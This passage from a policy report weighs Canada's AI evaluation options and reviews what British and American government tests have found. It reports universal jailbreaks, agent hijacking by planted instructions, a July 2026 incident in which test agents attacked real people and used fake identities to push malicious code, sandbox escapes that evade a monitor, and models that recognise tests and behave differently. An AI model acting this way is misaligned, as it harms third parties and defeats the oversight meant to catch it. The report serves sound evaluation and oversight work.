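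Grants are easier to pool than tests because most research needs neither secret information nor a developer's permission. A single panel can also choose projects for several countries. But the fund doesn't give Canada any testers, and a government won't learn what the latest model can do from most alignment research.

### Canada and Britain

On 13 October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed the AI safety partnership they first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office announcement uses firm wording for some activities and much weaker wording for others.

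| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Work together on compatible AI security standards | Committed |
| Choose priorities for future international standards | Committed |
| Share more information on AI security | Committed |
| Share lessons on making society more resilient | Committed |
| Hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods | Committed |
| Exchange staff | To be explored |
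| Coordinate evaluations | To be explored |

The two activities still to be explored would do the most for Canada's evaluation capacity. Sending two Canadians to the UK institute for a year would cost about C$400,000 at the rate used earlier, and they would come home knowing how to test a model before its release. Security clearance could be an obstacle, and developers, who give the UK institute access voluntarily, might object to foreign staff.

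"Coordinated evaluations" could mean that the two countries test different things, which would save money, or that both test the same model and compare results, which would catch mistakes. The governments need to decide which they want. The commitments have no deadlines or published budget, so it is hard to tell whether either side has kept them.

### Two declarations

Canada also signed two wider declarations in autumn 2026. Neither appears to bring any money for evaluation.

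The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations on 21 September. They called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Governments would still have to write the testing requirements into law.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear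 how anyone would enforce the promises.

The Paris Call may still help the Canadian institute, because Cohere has now publicly promised to allow some outside testing. The institute therefore has a stronger case for asking to evaluate Cohere's models and publish the results.

### What a country loses by relying on an ally

Canada's allies choose tests to answer their own questions. Britain has dropped bias from its institute's remit. Neither Britain nor the United States has much reason to check how a model behaves in Inuktitut, so Canada would have to pay for those tests itself.

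A country that relies on an ally's evaluations also depends on that ally's access to models. When American developers withheld new models from the UK institute in September 2026, a Canadian government that depended on British tests would also have had no results for those models. A separate team in Ottawa might not have got the new models either, but it could at least have tested those already on sale.

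A government also needs staff who can judge the results it receives. Someone who has never tested a model's hacking ability may not notice that a low token limit made the model look harmless. A government without such staff has to accept an ally's conclusions or ignore them.

The best evidence for repeating tests comes from the 2024 pilot described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). On the maths test, Singapore first measured the model's score at 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams compared code and found that their software read the answers differently and allowed different maximum answer lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Without the comparison, Singapore would have reported an error rate of about 10% instead of about 4%.

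On the reading test, the model's scores were 73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%. They differed mainly because the teams gave the model different instructions, and none of the results was a mistake. The American team had spent more time getting the model to perform as well as it could, and the comparison showed how much this affected the score.

Repeating an evaluation is most useful when the teams work separately. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of making a serious coding error. If two teams write their own code and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both make one is 1%. If they share the code, that chance is still 10%, and their matching results will give them false confidence.

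This conflicts with the Network's efforts to standardise. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that, after the pilot, members saved time by agreeing on their instructions for the hacking tests in advance. But errors in shared software affect everyone who uses it. It would be safer to share the tasks and scoring rules but have at least one member write its own code.

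Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that countries other than the United States and China could serve as independent evaluators. Canada could credibly evaluate most American and Chinese models, but not Cohere's, because the company receives so much public money.

It would be wasteful for ten countries to each run a complete evaluation of every model. Canada could lead on a few subjects, such as languages its researchers know well, and repeat part of its allies' work on the rest. Repeating a quarter of each of eight in-depth evaluations would cost the C$720,000 a year estimated earlier, or 16% of the institute's annual funding outside CIFAR. Canada could most easily start with models that have downloadable weights, because it can test them without asking a developer or an ally for access.

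## What have government evaluations found, and what have they changed?

Government evaluations have measured how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking and biology, and developers have fixed weaknesses that government testers reported. There is no clear public case of an evaluation stopping or delaying a model's release. Good results have become harder to interpret because the newest models often recognise that they may be in a test.

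### Two years of British tests

For its first two years, the UK's AISI shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In most tests, each model had ten attempts at each task.

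The hacking tasks range from beginners' exercises to expert tasks that usually need ten years' experience. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks meant for someone in the first few years of a security career. Two years later the best models completed half of them, and the institute had tested the first model that could complete any of the expert tasks.

In the institute's biology tests, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on difficult open-ended questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. In another study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (the institute gives a range of 2.8 to 7.9, which is probably the 95% range).

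An odds ratio sounds larger than the difference in success rates it represents. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, a ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of the other group did. That would still be a large effect, but writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, and the institute checked only some of the protocols in a laboratory.

AISI updated its hacking results in May 2026. In November 2025, it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete was doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Two models released after February did better than either trend predicted.

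The estimate is based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR used different tasks and found that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.2 months. The similar results make the trend more credible, but they don't show that successful attacks on real, defended networks are growing at the same rate.

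Safeguards have improved, but the institute still found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it tested, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. An expert took ten minutes to break one system's protection against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and needed a new method. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that much expert time would still cost only about $1,000, although few people have the skill.

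These were two different systems, and the institute did not name them, so the result doesn't show that any one company improved. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. It attributed the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort each company made.

### The American tests of DeepSeek

The US centre did name the models when it evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek in autumn 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, presents censorship as a risk alongside the security problems.

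BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

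The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to put down to chance or small differences in method. But the 8% applies only to the attacks the centre used. The UK institute's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, so a determined attacker would succeed against an American model much more often than 8% of the time.

The jailbreaking result also matters less than it seems for DeepSeek, because anyone can download the company's models and remove their safeguards. The hijacking result is more useful to a business, because a company that uses an AI agent to read its email could lose data to an outsider even if all its staff are honest. But to judge that risk, the company would need the actual hijacking rates, since "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

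The comparison has other weaknesses. R1 came out in January 2025, more than six months before GPT-5, so part of the performance gap is due to R1's age. The centre found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but a business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers faces different costs. DeepSeek's use had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but from a low base, because R1 only made the company famous that month.

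The centre also had a political reason to find fault, given the Trump administration's ambitions for American AI. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a test of Chinese and American models by a government without a large AI industry would be more convincing.

### Fixes, restrictions and warnings

The clearest effects of government testing are fixes to particular products. In September 2025, OpenAI credited the US centre with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a universal jailbreak.

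Companies have an incentive to praise government partners. Both developers also employ their own people to look for such flaws and might eventually have found these themselves. Finding them sooner is still a benefit, because a security flaw is dangerous for as long as it stays open.

Evaluators deserve less credit for the general improvement in safeguards. AISI attributes this improvement to extra layers of protection that several companies added, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations as they happen. The companies would probably have built these layers anyway, since they also face pressure from customers and the press, but AISI's attacks showed them where the layers failed.

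The best-known restricted release appears to have been the developer's own decision. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public. The UK institute had tested the model before its limited launch, and its results may have supported the decision. But Anthropic had its own evidence of the model's capabilities, and nothing public suggests it would have chosen differently without the UK tests.

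It's even harder to trace procurement decisions to an evaluation. After the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on those models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Some governments had acted long before, including Australia's, which banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. The evaluation gave officials better reasons for a policy that many already supported.

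Evaluations have had a more direct influence on security advice. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations and published guidance in 2026 on using AI to find weaknesses in software. Measuring a trend before the attacks arrive gives companies more time to prepare, although criminals' growing use of AI would eventually have led to warnings anyway.

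### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK institute's testing caused a security incident. In 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber test, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

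The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Its staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the agents had begun acting outside the test on 25 July.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as is usual in a capability test, switched off the developers' safeguards. It had no system for monitoring the test live. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going beyond its limits. Agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistakes don't fully explain their behaviour.

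Private testers made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, so it widened the search to 481 million. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also breached the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

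Britain's AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most activity around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the two-month pause, several teams worked on the protections that Narayan described to Parliament and on safer test designs, with help from the NCSC. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time the incident became public.

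The institute has not published the cost. If 20 technical staff on the top advertised package had spent the two months on this work, their pay would have come to almost £500,000. The delay probably mattered more, because new models kept coming out while the riskiest tests were on hold. A smaller institute could have lost most of a year's testing.

Tighter containment can also make a test less realistic. A real attacker has internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. The institute addresses this by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach, which takes more engineering than switching access on or off.

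In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic promised changes partly in response to the incident. The British report was not the only reason for them, because Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own five days earlier. Anthropic later examined the British transcripts in detail, which it could do only because the institute had disclosed the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 acted outside its task.

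### Models that recognise a test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 could be excused because it treated the people it targeted as part of the simulation. The researchers reran the scenario in a safe simulation. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

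AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in these reruns but mentioned more often that they might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models may behave as badly as the older ones when nothing looks like a test.

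The problem has since worsened. In a UK test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 test runs and 1,000 real uses, assuming the model wrongly suspects a test in only 10% of real uses.

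| | Model suspects a test | Model does not | Cases of misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test runs | 960 | 40 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 real uses | 100 | 900 | 180 | 18% |

The testers would measure less than a twentieth of the real rate. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 independent runs, testers can normally be 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.6%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and testers can't rule out a rate as high as 14% from 20 runs alone.

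The example assumes the worst, since a model can mention the possibility of a test and then behave exactly as it would have anyway. The important question is how much awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour, and cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 hardly answered it. Anthropic did use the model's internal signals to estimate that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the estimate doesn't show whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

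Researchers can measure how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested by running the same test with and without a hint. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher called the work very tentative because it took only a few days and the comparison used a single task. The line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. But the method is cheap enough for any public evaluator to use.

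Testers can also try to remove the clues by using ordinary-looking tasks, real software and realistic files. Containment then matters more, because a test that is hard to tell from real life can have real consequences when something goes wrong.

Evaluators can also look for signs that a model is hiding something. The UK institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests for evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. It found none, although a few models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed sandbagging that the reasoning didn't mention. The institute has also trained small detectors on models' internal signals. These worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

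Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps itself, according to AISI findings reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best result from earlier models was about six minutes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had warned in May that oversight could weaken in this way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than expected.

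The same research measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is also useful because a determined user might get around the refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

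Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice, because a model in real use could also mistake its surroundings for a simulation. A bad result is therefore still a strong warning, but a good result is much weaker evidence of safety than it was two years ago. This problem affects capability tests less, because a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the setting was real.

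### Advice without a veto

Critics of the institutes object that an evaluator who can't block a release can only give advice. The UK institute's record partly supports them. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and companies still sold those systems.

Defenders reply that information changes what developers, buyers and regulators do. For developers, this argument is strongest when the problem is easy to fix. OpenAI had a strong reason to fix two security flaws within a day, because they threatened its own customers. It would be much harder to persuade a company to hold back a profitable model for months, and no company is publicly known to have done so on a government evaluator's advice.

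Buyers can use a result only if they see it and know which model it describes. The British report found that one system's safeguards took 40 times as much effort to break as another's, but it did not name the systems, so a hospital could not use the result to choose between them. The American report on DeepSeek did name the models, but the centre has since stopped publishing its research. So far, the argument that evaluations help buyers is mostly a reason to publish more of them.

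Regulators could make the most use of evaluations, but there is little evidence yet of how the EU will apply its new power to order a company to reduce a risk. Governments can also act on a warning without any authority over the developer, for example by telling hospitals and power companies to fix their systems before a new model becomes widely available.

A veto would not have helped in every case either. No American regulator could have recalled the DeepSeek models people had already downloaded. The July incident happened during testing, with a model Anthropic offered only by invitation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's staff had begun using it. The paper therefore argues for gradual release and continuous monitoring,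 with testing before release as just one part of the system.

Evaluation awareness makes a veto riskier, because a company whose launch depends on the result has a strong reason to train its model to pass. The public would probably trust an official pass too much. A narrower power to make a company fix a specific weakness and submit to a retest would avoid much of this problem. That power would have suited the case where an expert broke a system's biological safeguards in ten minutes, because the method was already public and the company could have tested for it before launch.
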